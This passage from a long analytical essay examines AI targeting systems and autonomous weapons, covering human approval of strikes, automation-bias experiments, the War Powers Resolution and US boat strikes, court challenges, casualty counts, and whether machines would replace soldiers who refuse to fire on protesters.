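| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Targeted killing | Corrected the gun's aim for the satellite delay | Chose him and fired | Mostly unnamed officials; no Israeli account |
| Al-Rawi, 2024 | Bystander in a retaliatory strike | Helped find targets that night, perhaps not this one | Approved the strike | Death admitted; no record of AI's role in this strike |
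| Khamenei and Larijani, 2026 | Targeted killings | Undisclosed | Chose both men | Deaths certain; how Israel found them is not public |
| Minab school, 2026 | Strike on a supposed military site | Reportedly recommended the site, using an outdated label | Reportedly approved the target | Unnamed sources; Pentagon inquiry unpublished |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | Combat | Selected and attacked soldiers | Chose the area and launched | A drone maker's account; no confirmation cited from either army |
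| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Wartime strike that killed civilians | Steered, and perhaps recognised the tanks | Chose fuel tanks as the target | Forensic analysis; unclear how the drone identified its target |

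## Does a person who approves each strike keep control?

Governments that use AI targeting systems usually respond to critics by saying that a human approves every strike. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the retired American general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision to attack the school in Minab. If he is right, human approval did not prevent the attack. Approving each strike gives a person little control if they can't find out enough about the target or can't refuse.

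### What a real check needs

Lawyers and diplomats call the standard they want "meaningful human control". A person must understand a weapon, limit its use and be able to stop it, so pressing a button to approve a strike isn't enough. Lushenko (2026) points out in *AI, trust, and the war room* that it is unclear how to measure this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions that make the idea more concrete. The system's behaviour has to respond to the human's reasons, and it must be possible to trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Suppose an officer who would never knowingly bomb a house full of children approves a strike because nobody mentioned that a family had moved in. The strike fails the first condition because it didn't respond to the officer's reasons.

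A reviewer needs time to read the file and information from outside the system under review. The phone records that raised a man's score can't confirm that the score is right, and reading the same database twice won't expose an outdated label. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject or postpone a strike without suffering for it. An officer whose commander shouts when there are too few targets has that authority formally but can't use it freely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) similarly argues that oversight fails when people move too fast, can't see the underlying data, or work in a culture that rewards speed.

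Time is the easiest of these to measure. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked in Gaza would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, which a team of 100 could finish in less than five weeks. A large intelligence service could probably find 100 people if it thought the job important, so using the software didn't require such quick reviews.

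Both figures come from anonymous testimony. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders who accept weak evidence may also accept a short check.

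Another useful number is the share of names that reviewers reject. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of the list, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people on their own side. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents on both human and machine failures, including faulty identification software and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

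People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when they have good reason to follow it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that told crews always to trust their own judgment would not have saved the passengers, although it would have helped in 2003.

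Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to find out when people follow a machine's advice. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds per picture. In most of these rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after participants had answered, and they could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether it was right.

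Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and was 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people readier to follow it, which supports a limited form of the worry. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often sensible, since the adviser was as likely to be right as wrong.

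When the adviser was still in training, people followed an AI more often than a human, apparently because they gave unfinished software the benefit of the doubt that they denied a trainee analyst. This less noticed result should concern armies that rush new software into service.

### Are soldiers more careful?

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials in these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between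 the groups.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It's less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them about AI, but neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds significantly predicted who followed bad advice. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

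The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make too little trust a much more common mistake than too much. That number is probably too high. The researchers say they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are about what they would have found by counting every easy round with an AI adviser. If so, many of the supposed rejections may be cases in which participants were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

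*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people deferred to the machine far more often. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

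When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in one experiment and 67.3% in the other. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and from 65.0% to 41.3%, respectively. They changed their answers even though they had been warned when the robot was introduced that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

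Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting, and the participants weren't soldiers. But an officer who sees only a name and a score is in a similar position to the participants, who couldn't check the robot's advice because the symbol had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could consult a guide, and they followed bad advice much less. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the guide was the reason, but they suggest that independent information helps more than a warning does.

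Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed the kind of officers who later become generals and admirals. In October 2023 they read randomly assembled descriptions of military AI systems and rated their trust in each. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those in which a human shared control. The number of civilian deaths affected trust most, and trust fell to 0.47 when that number was highest.

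These officers don't trust machines unconditionally. But the experiment measured what they said, and each description gave the number of civilians who would die, which a real reviewer can only estimate before a strike. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. That distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because an AI targeting system may count as an intelligence tool until somebody bombs the people on its list.

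### How speed and volume change the job

An officer who receives three proposed targets a day can ask whether there is a good reason to attack each one, but an officer who receives three hundred will probably look for an obvious reason to stop and approve the rest. The rules may be the same, but the second officer approves strikes by default and needs a reason to spare someone.

More accurate software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on an automated system when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has just seen 99 correct recommendations is unlikely to check the next one closely.

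Saving labour also removes people who might object. The head of the agency responsible for Maven said that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. If so, some of the people it replaces might have noticed mistakes. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software of this kind has received comparatively little attention because the debate has focused on autonomous weapons.

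Software estimates can also take the place of judgment. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but humanitarian law requires an attacker to weigh their deaths against the value of the target, and the two have no common unit. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), by Jessica Dorsey, warns that relying too heavily on such software can displace the judgment the law requires.

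For some years the United States required a more senior officer to approve any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. A commander could easily treat this limit as an allowance. If the limit is 15 and the software estimates 12 deaths, the strike looks acceptable before anybody has asked whether the target is worth 12 lives, or whether waiting until morning would spare most of them. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018.

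Estimating how many people a strike will kill can also restrain an army, if someone later compares the estimate with the number who actually died. Dorsey recommends such comparisons so that armies can correct estimates that are consistently too low. Nobody can make that comparison with an officer's unrecorded hunch that a house was "probably empty".

### What software could add

Supporters of these systems claim that faster data processing could reduce human error and limit harm to civilians. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes this claim but questions whether evidence from recent wars supports it. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends Israel's procedures by arguing that people corroborate the software's intelligence and lawyers review the proposed attack. Reviewers who follow those procedures have independent information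 and a chance to object.

Targeting without AI can also go badly wrong. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the military's list of sites it must not attack, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading it. Software that checks each proposed target against such a list, and blocks the strike if the list isn't loaded, would be a clear improvement.

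Software could also show a range for expected civilian deaths instead of a single number, so that a reviewer can see how uncertain the estimate is. It could record who approved a strike, what was on their screen and how long they looked at it. Anyone with access to this log could check whether reviews took 20 seconds or 20 minutes without relying on anonymous officers.

There is little evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm so far. Shabibi examined its early use in American strikes in Somalia and found no sign of a reduction. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, but the software may not have caused the increase, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

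### What would make approval more than a formality?

One proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or to show it only when they ask. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists them among the designs meant to reduce excessive reliance on AI. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying them, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which they worked. In their own experiments, participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed theirs when it disagreed. Getting people to decide first may therefore achieve little unless they also have evidence to rely on.

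The most effective designs prompt users to verify a system's output independently, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. A screen listing the reasons for a man's score might therefore reassure a reviewer without making the score any more reliable. A second analyst who hasn't seen the score and works from different sources would be a better but more expensive check.

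Reviewers should also know how well a system has performed in tests. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible only if the claim is accurate, and in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. An army that exaggerates its software's reliability could mislead the officers who pay most attention to how reliable the software is.

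Some designs block options that the software classifies as unsafe. *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that this can prevent harm but may weaken the overseer's moral responsibility, which is a large part of the reason for having a human there. The trade-off seems worthwhile when the software blocks a strike on a protected hospital. It would be much harder to defend if the software left a commander with only one target to approve.

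*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and screen design second. Commanders could cap the number of cases each reviewer handles in a day and have someone outside their chain of command decide the reviewers' promotions. They could also require a specialist in civilian harm to assess each site, which reportedly didn't happen in Minab. These measures are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested them, and a wartime commander would be under pressure to suspend them.

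An army could find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by secretly adding false targets to their lists and counting how many they approve. Airports similarly test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The tests would have to continue for years, because habits change. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

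Giving the person who approves strikes plenty of time, several independent sources and full authority to refuse mainly helps a government hit its intended target. A secret police officer with all three would have meaningful control over the weapon and could still approve a strike on an exiled journalist. Careful checking is also easiest in targeted killing, where the list may contain a single name.

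## How does remote killing escape legislatures, courts and the public?

An operator who checks a target carefully can prevent a mistake, but has little say over whether the government should be killing people at all. In a democracy, that decision belongs to legislators, judges and voters. The United States is the best-documented case, partly because officials there have had to defend their reasoning to Congress and in court. The American operations that tested this oversight involved drones, aircraft and missiles, not AI. But officials could reuse the same arguments for autonomous weapons, because these would keep a state's own people at least as safe as drones do.

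### When is bombing not "hostilities"?

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report it to Congress within 48 hours, then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress approves. The deadline matters because it takes effect without a vote. Otherwise, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a war it never approved, because since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president has been able to veto a resolution ordering a withdrawal.

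The law doesn't define "hostilities". A House committee said at the time that the word was somewhat broader than "armed conflict" and could include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, government lawyers proposed a much narrower meaning, which required American units to be exchanging fire with an enemy.

In 2011 the United States joined NATO's air campaign in Libya, and its aircraft and Predator drones were still in action when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May. Harold Koh, who had defended the legality of American drone strikes the year before, told senators in *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011) that the campaign could continue. He argued that American forces had a supporting role in a NATO mission with a UN mandate, they faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the force they used was modest.

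Koh denied being indifferent to Libyan lives, and argued that the main threat to civilians came from Muammar Gaddafi's army. But he thought the Congress of 1973 had mostly worried about the safety of American troops and about wars the country couldn't get out of. That is a reasonable account of what legislators had learned from Vietnam, but it also means that the law restrains presidents less when no American is in danger.

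Koh presented this as a narrow argument and said he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four facts had been missing. The argument persuaded few of the people who had to accept it, but the campaign continued. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive, had disagreed with it. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* recounts that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved, with bipartisan support, a text stating that the drone strikes were hostilities.

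### The same argument at sea

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific too. The White House reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which started the 60-day clock. As the deadline approached in early November, a senior official told the *Washington Examiner* why it didn't apply. The reasoning has four steps:

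1. The 60-day limit covers only hostilities.
2. "Even at its broadest", the law is about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way".
3. Drones launched from distant ships carry out most of the strikes, so nobody on the boats can hit back.
4. The strikes are therefore not hostilities, and the president may continue them without approval.

The deadline would apply if the crews could shoot back. Because they can't, it doesn't apply, however many people are killed. In the threshold argument, weapons that keep the attackers safe make force easier to use by making it less politically damaging. Here the attackers' safety also removes a legal limit.

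The argument goes well beyond Koh's. In the boat campaign, the United States kills with its own drones, without a UN mandate and not in support of anyone else's mission. Of Koh's four facts, only the low risk to American forces clearly applies. Roll Call (2025) reported that the administration also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton years, so it could claim some precedent for its view. But presidents of both parties had reported long-range strikes to Congress as hostilities, including cruise missile attacks in 1998 and strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Those operations ended almost at once, so calling them hostilities did not constrain the president.

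The administration also says that it is in an armed conflict with the drug traffickers. It needs this claim because, outside armed conflict, human rights law would require it to arrest the crews if it could. Just Security considers it nonsensical to claim an armed conflict while denying "hostilities", since Congress chose "hostilities" as the broader word. Obama's lawyers had done something similar over Libya. In *Questions for the Record*, Koh (2011) agreed in a written answer to a senator that American forces were in an armed conflict there for the purposes of international law. A government that succeeds with both claims gets wartime permission to kill without the domestic limits on going to war.

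By 2 November 2025 the United States had announced 15 boat strikes that killed 65 people. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. Roughly three-quarters of those 249 deaths therefore came after the deadline. The latest strike reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) took place on 30 November. Many of these deaths may not be targeted killings in the strict sense, because the order behind the campaign reportedly doesn't require the military to identify anyone on board before attacking.

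### Would danger to soldiers have made a difference?

The war on Iran suggests that Congress would not have stopped the campaign even if sailors had been dying. Thirteen American service members had died by May 2026, when the 60 days ran out. The White House then told Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire in April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) points out that the navy was still blockading Iran and had fired on Iranian vessels since the ceasefire. Earlier presidents had also avoided the deadline after losing troops. In 1983 the Reagan administration maintained that marines in Lebanon were not in hostilities, although attacks had killed four of them.

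So a determined president can get around the law whatever the weapon, but some arguments allow more than others. Over Iran, the White House had to say that the fighting had ended, and each new exchange of fire made this harder to believe. The boat argument lets a president keep killing indefinitely while denying that hostilities exist.

Congress still has the power to intervene. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Bert, a retired admiral of the Coast Guard, which would ordinarily stop and search such boats, argues that Congress could end the boat strikes through the annual defence bill. But the Senate voted down a resolution against the strikes in 2025, and on 19 November 2026 it rejected a withdrawal from the war on Iran by 51 votes to 48, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war* (2026).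 Three Republicans supported the withdrawal and one Democrat opposed it. Party loyalty seems to shield a president from Congress at least as much as the use of drones does.

### Why American courts stay out

In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American preacher hiding in Yemen, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son, who was reportedly on a list of targets. Judge John Bates dismissed the case. He ruled that the father had no standing to sue for an adult son who could have gone to court himself. He also reached a conclusion he called "somewhat unsettling", that the decision to kill was a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

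A drone strike killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman two weeks later. Their family sued the officials responsible. In 2014, Judge Rosemary Collyer decided that a court could consider the matter after all, but she dismissed the suit because the law gave relatives no way to claim damages from officials for such a killing. As a result of the two rulings, no court decided whether killing al-Aulaqi was lawful, either before or after his death.

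Lawsuits over the killing of foreigners have also failed. A 2012 strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. An appeals court dismissed his relatives' case in 2017 because it, too, raised a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

The case closest to AI targeting involved Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the NSA's leaked SKYNET slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. In 2017 he sued with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five airstrikes in Syria. Judge Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim because the slides didn't show that anyone had decided to kill him. She let Kareem's continue until the government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2021 an appeals court held that he hadn't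 plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. A person wrongly flagged by software would be in the same position, because he would need evidence found only in the government's file to get access to that file.

American courts are reluctant to judge military action of any kind. They dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a medicine factory in Sudan that American cruise missiles destroyed in 1998. Capture differs from killing because a prisoner can ask a judge to review his detention. In 2008, the Supreme Court extended this right to foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay. When two men survived one of the boat strikes in 2025, the United States sent them back to their home countries. It may have had several reasons, but the decision meant that no judge had to consider what law allowed the military to hold them or to shoot at them.

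The boat strikes have given relatives of the dead one new way to sue. The government is normally immune from lawsuits unless a statute says otherwise, and a shipping statute allows claims that could succeed against a private ship owner. Relatives of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two Trinidadians who died in a strike on 14 October 2025, rely on that statute in their *First Amended Complaint* (2026). They say the men were on their way home after fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela. Beecher Local's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes* (2026) reported that the government asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, without discussing whether the killings were lawful. No ruling had been reported by early December.

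In November 2026 the crew of an Ecuadorian fishing boat sued under the same statute. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reports their claim that Ecuador's navy searched the boat for three hours, found nothing wrong and let it go. Hours later, they say, two drones set it on fire, burning two of the 18 people on board. Armed men on a nearby ship, some of whom looked like US Coast Guard personnel, then allegedly tied up the rest of the crew. No court has tested these allegations, but these plaintiffs can at least testify. Both they and the Trinidadian families are asking only for damages, so neither case is likely to end the strikes by itself.

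### Courts in other countries

Judges can rule on targeted killing if they choose to, as Israel's Supreme Court did in 2006. It held that some targeted killings are lawful and others are not. The state must have strong evidence about the person, arrest him instead if that is feasible, and hold an independent inquiry afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but the army is the first to apply them, and the public rarely sees how it does so.

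Courts elsewhere have mostly been asked to rule on other states' strikes, which is harder. In 2013 a Pakistani court declared American drone strikes illegal and told its own government to stop them, with no obvious effect on American policy. In Britain, Noor Khan, whose father had died in a strike in Pakistan, argued that British officials who passed intelligence to the United States might be accessories to murder. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused to consider the claim because doing so would have required it to condemn American conduct.

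Bin Ali Jaber's relatives also sued Germany, because signals for American drones pass through the air base at Ramstein. In 2019 a court ordered the German government to check whether the strikes complied with international law. A higher court reversed that order the next year, and the Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint in 2025. But the Constitutional Court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad in some circumstances, so a later case with stronger facts could succeed. Long-range killing depends on bases, data links and allies' intelligence, so courts in several countries can examine parts of it, though few have ordered anything yet.

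### Who counts the dead?

Voters can't object to deaths they don't know about. In July 2016 the Obama administration published its first official total for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, a category that included Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It counted 64 to 116 non-combatants killed in 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which collected reports from the places that were hit, counted 380 to 801 civilian deaths. The official figures amount to about one civilian death for every four to seven strikes, and the Bureau's to roughly one or two per strike.

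Each side had information the other lacked. The government had intelligence about who the dead were, while the Bureau relied on local reporting, and militants sometimes have reason to claim that their dead were civilians. But the government was judging its own strikes. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. In 2016 the administration denied doing so. Without a list of strikes and names, outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

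Obama also ordered the director of national intelligence to publish such totals every year. The Trump administration missed the 2018 report, then revoked the requirement in March 2019, calling it "superfluous". The rest of Obama's order, on protecting civilians, stayed in place. By then Congress had required the Pentagon to report the civilians it killed, so the public mainly lost information about the CIA.

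The boat campaign is a different problem because the government announces the strikes itself. Turse (2025) keeps a running count from these announcements in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People*. The killing has continued even though the public has known the approximate death toll throughout. The public mostly doesn't know who the victims were, because wreckage sinks and there are no neighbours for a reporter to interview.

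In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) argues that drones help officials avoid public oversight. In two sets of experiments, he and his colleagues varied details about the targets of American drone strikes, such as their sex, skin colour and location. No single detail did much to raise support. Support was highest among people who were given none of these details, which suggests that people accept a strike most readily when they aren't told who the target is.

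The government has also withheld its legal reasoning. The Office of Legal Counsel finished its opinion on the boat strikes on 5 September 2025, three days after the first attack. Members of Congress could read it in private that November. The ACLU, which is suing to make it public, quotes one senator's view that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". The executive doesn't always keep such opinions secret. It released a heavily redacted one within days of the operation that captured Venezuela's president (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*).

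Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in September 2026 that the government had treated the boat opinion as its "working law", which defeated two of the government's grounds for keeping it secret. A third, the privilege for advice to the president, might still protect the whole document, unless officials have shared it too widely. Engelmayer told the government to list everyone who had seen the opinion, in a filing only he would read. The government objected that even this would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October, Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, called its arguments "baseless" and upheld the demand.

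### Checks inside the Pentagon

When legislatures, courts and the public find out little, officials whose job is to object matter more. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, removed the top lawyers of the armed services, saying he didn't want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". A president is entitled to advisers who want his policies to succeed, and the Office of Legal Counsel can approve an operation without asking these lawyers. But in an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the boat strikes, a retired military lawyer said that consulting them is valuable because they know the law of war and targeting.

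In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently tests new weapons from 94 people to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save $300 million a year. An army that buys AI needs these testers more, because software failures are harder to see than failures in a gun. The Pentagon also began to dismantle the offices it had set up under President Biden to reduce civilian harm.

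None of these people could have vetoed a presidential order, but they write the assessments that journalists, legislators and courts later request. If nobody investigates a strike, there will be no assessment to release under a freedom of information request.

### What does AI add?

Autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems could make this worse in at least three ways. The first is secrecy about the software. Legislators can't ask useful questions about a system if the military doesn't record its use, as may have happened with the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Dorsey and Moffett note in their article for the Lieber Institute that many machine learning models produce answers without reasons a person can follow, so even a complete record may not show why a system made a recommendation.

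Responsibility for a killing is also divided among many people. One group labels the training data, a company builds the model, a commander sets the cut-off for targeting and an officer approves the name. Each can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone. Large bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, and a willing court could hold the commander responsible for the whole process. But a family that wants to sue has to name a defendant, which is harder when so many people were involved.

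Finally, fewer people would know about an unlawful killing, so a leak would be less likely. Suppose that each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a reporter. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 86% if 2,000 people know and about 2% if 20 do. Real people influence each other, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the staff cuts that the head of Maven's agency boasted of would have the side effect of making leaks less likely.

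Digital systems can also make secrets easier to expose, because one person with access can copy more than hundreds of clerks could reveal by talking. Edward Snowden copied and leaked files, as did Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for leaking documents about the American drone programme. Six Israeli officers were enough to expose Lavender. The firms that supply the software could also disclose information, and some have quarrelled openly with the Pentagon over how it is used.

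Machines also leave records that soldiers don't. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called it a "righteous strike". Reporters used security footage and interviews to reconstruct the last hours of the targeted driver, an aid worker, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks. The New York Times later sued for the drone's footage and obtained it. It also obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm, which showed that the military had rarely visited the places it bombed.

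These successes helped create the civilian-harm offices that the Pentagon has since cut. Nobody lost their job over the Kabul strike. Journalists can establish what happened, at great expense and usually after the victims are dead, but they depend on others to impose consequences. Likewise, a log restrains a government only if somebody independent has the right to read it.

### Is outside control in a government's interest?

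Governments might accept more oversight if it made their strikes more acceptable to the public. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a March 2021 survey experiment on this question. It first compares French and American drone strikes against militants in Africa. Both countries used the same type of aircraft, with similar results, including civilian deaths, but the French strikes attracted 60% less media coverage and some observers treated them as more legitimate.

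The experiment varied whether a country used drones tactically, to support its forces in battle, or strategically, to kill leaders in places where it wasn't officially fighting. It also varied whether the country set its own limits on strikes or accepted limits shared with other states. Respondents considered strikes more legitimate when outsiders appeared to have more control over them. For tactical strikes under shared limits, they could even absolve the country of blame for killing civilians.

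This finding gives a democratic government a selfish reason to accept real scrutiny. It is less encouraging for strategic strikes, which include most targeted killing, because the effect was strongest for other strikes. Respondents were also reacting to the appearance of control, so a government could probably win much of the same approval with a review panel that it appoints itself and has never stopped a strike.

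## Would machines replace the soldiers who refuse to fire on their own people?

People who live under a dictatorship can't count on a legislature, a court or an election to stop their government from killing them. Their best protection may be that some of the police and soldiers ordered to do the killing might refuse. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early report on autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, warned that emotionless robots would suit dictators who fear that their troops will turn on them. Two years later, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* added that a ruler could order robots to attack protesters so brutally that human forces given the same order would mutiny.

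A ruler who wants to shoot a crowd of 100,000 needs people to pass on the order, drive the trucks and pull the triggers. Any of them can disobey, stay at home or change sides, which researchers call defection. In the cost model of why governments use force, the risk of mutiny helps deter a massacre, and for an unpopular dictator it may be the main deterrent. Machines would reduce that risk, but the argument that they would therefore make state violence easier fails if defections rarely change the outcome, or if machines can't do what the soldiers did.

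### Does it matter whether soldiers defect?

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Security forces defected, meaning they stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

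According to the article, defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure multiplies the odds of success against failure. It can't multiply the probability of success, because nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection. Campaigns without one must therefore have succeeded at least a quarter of the time, and 46 times a quarter is far more than 100%. If a campaign has a 25% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying them by 46 gives about 15 to 1, or a 94% chance. The effect is still very large, but the chance has risen less than fourfold.

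It is harder to tell whether defections cause campaigns to succeed. The data record whether a defection happened before the campaign ended, but not whether it came before the government started to lose. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a government they can see collapsing, so some defections may result from a campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causality. They also found that defections made no significant difference to violent campaigns, and that nonviolent methods didn't significantly increase the chance of a defection.

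The data also leave out movements that the police crushed before anyone noticed them. In most of those cases the police presumably obeyed, so the data may understate how much obedience helps a ruler. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reproduced the original results on how well nonviolent resistance works, then examined this problem of overlooked cases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the article. They found misreported results, and the advantage of nonviolent campaigns didn't hold under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Corrected tables for the book appeared in April 2026. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan responded with a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title describes the evidence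 as "surprisingly strong". This dispute is mainly about whether peaceful movements do better than armed ones. The argument about machines depends only on the narrower claim that rulers are more likely to fall when their forces won't fight for them, which is plausible whichever side is right.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government and withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns. So against a peaceful crowd, the typical disobedient policeman may be someone who arrives late, aims over people's heads or falsely reports that the street was empty. A ruler may not know how often this happens. Replacing the policeman with a machine would end this disobedience without anyone having to confront him.

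### When troops held back, and when they fired

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. But some members of the factory militias had failed to report for duty, and three local Communist Party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and pulled their men back, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

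The crackdown in Leipzig failed largely because nobody wanted to be responsible for starting it, though few people openly mutinied. Such hesitation protects a crowd only if the weapons don't fire until somebody gives an order. If autonomous weapons had been on the ring road, programmed to stop any march, the same hesitation in Berlin could have led to a massacre.

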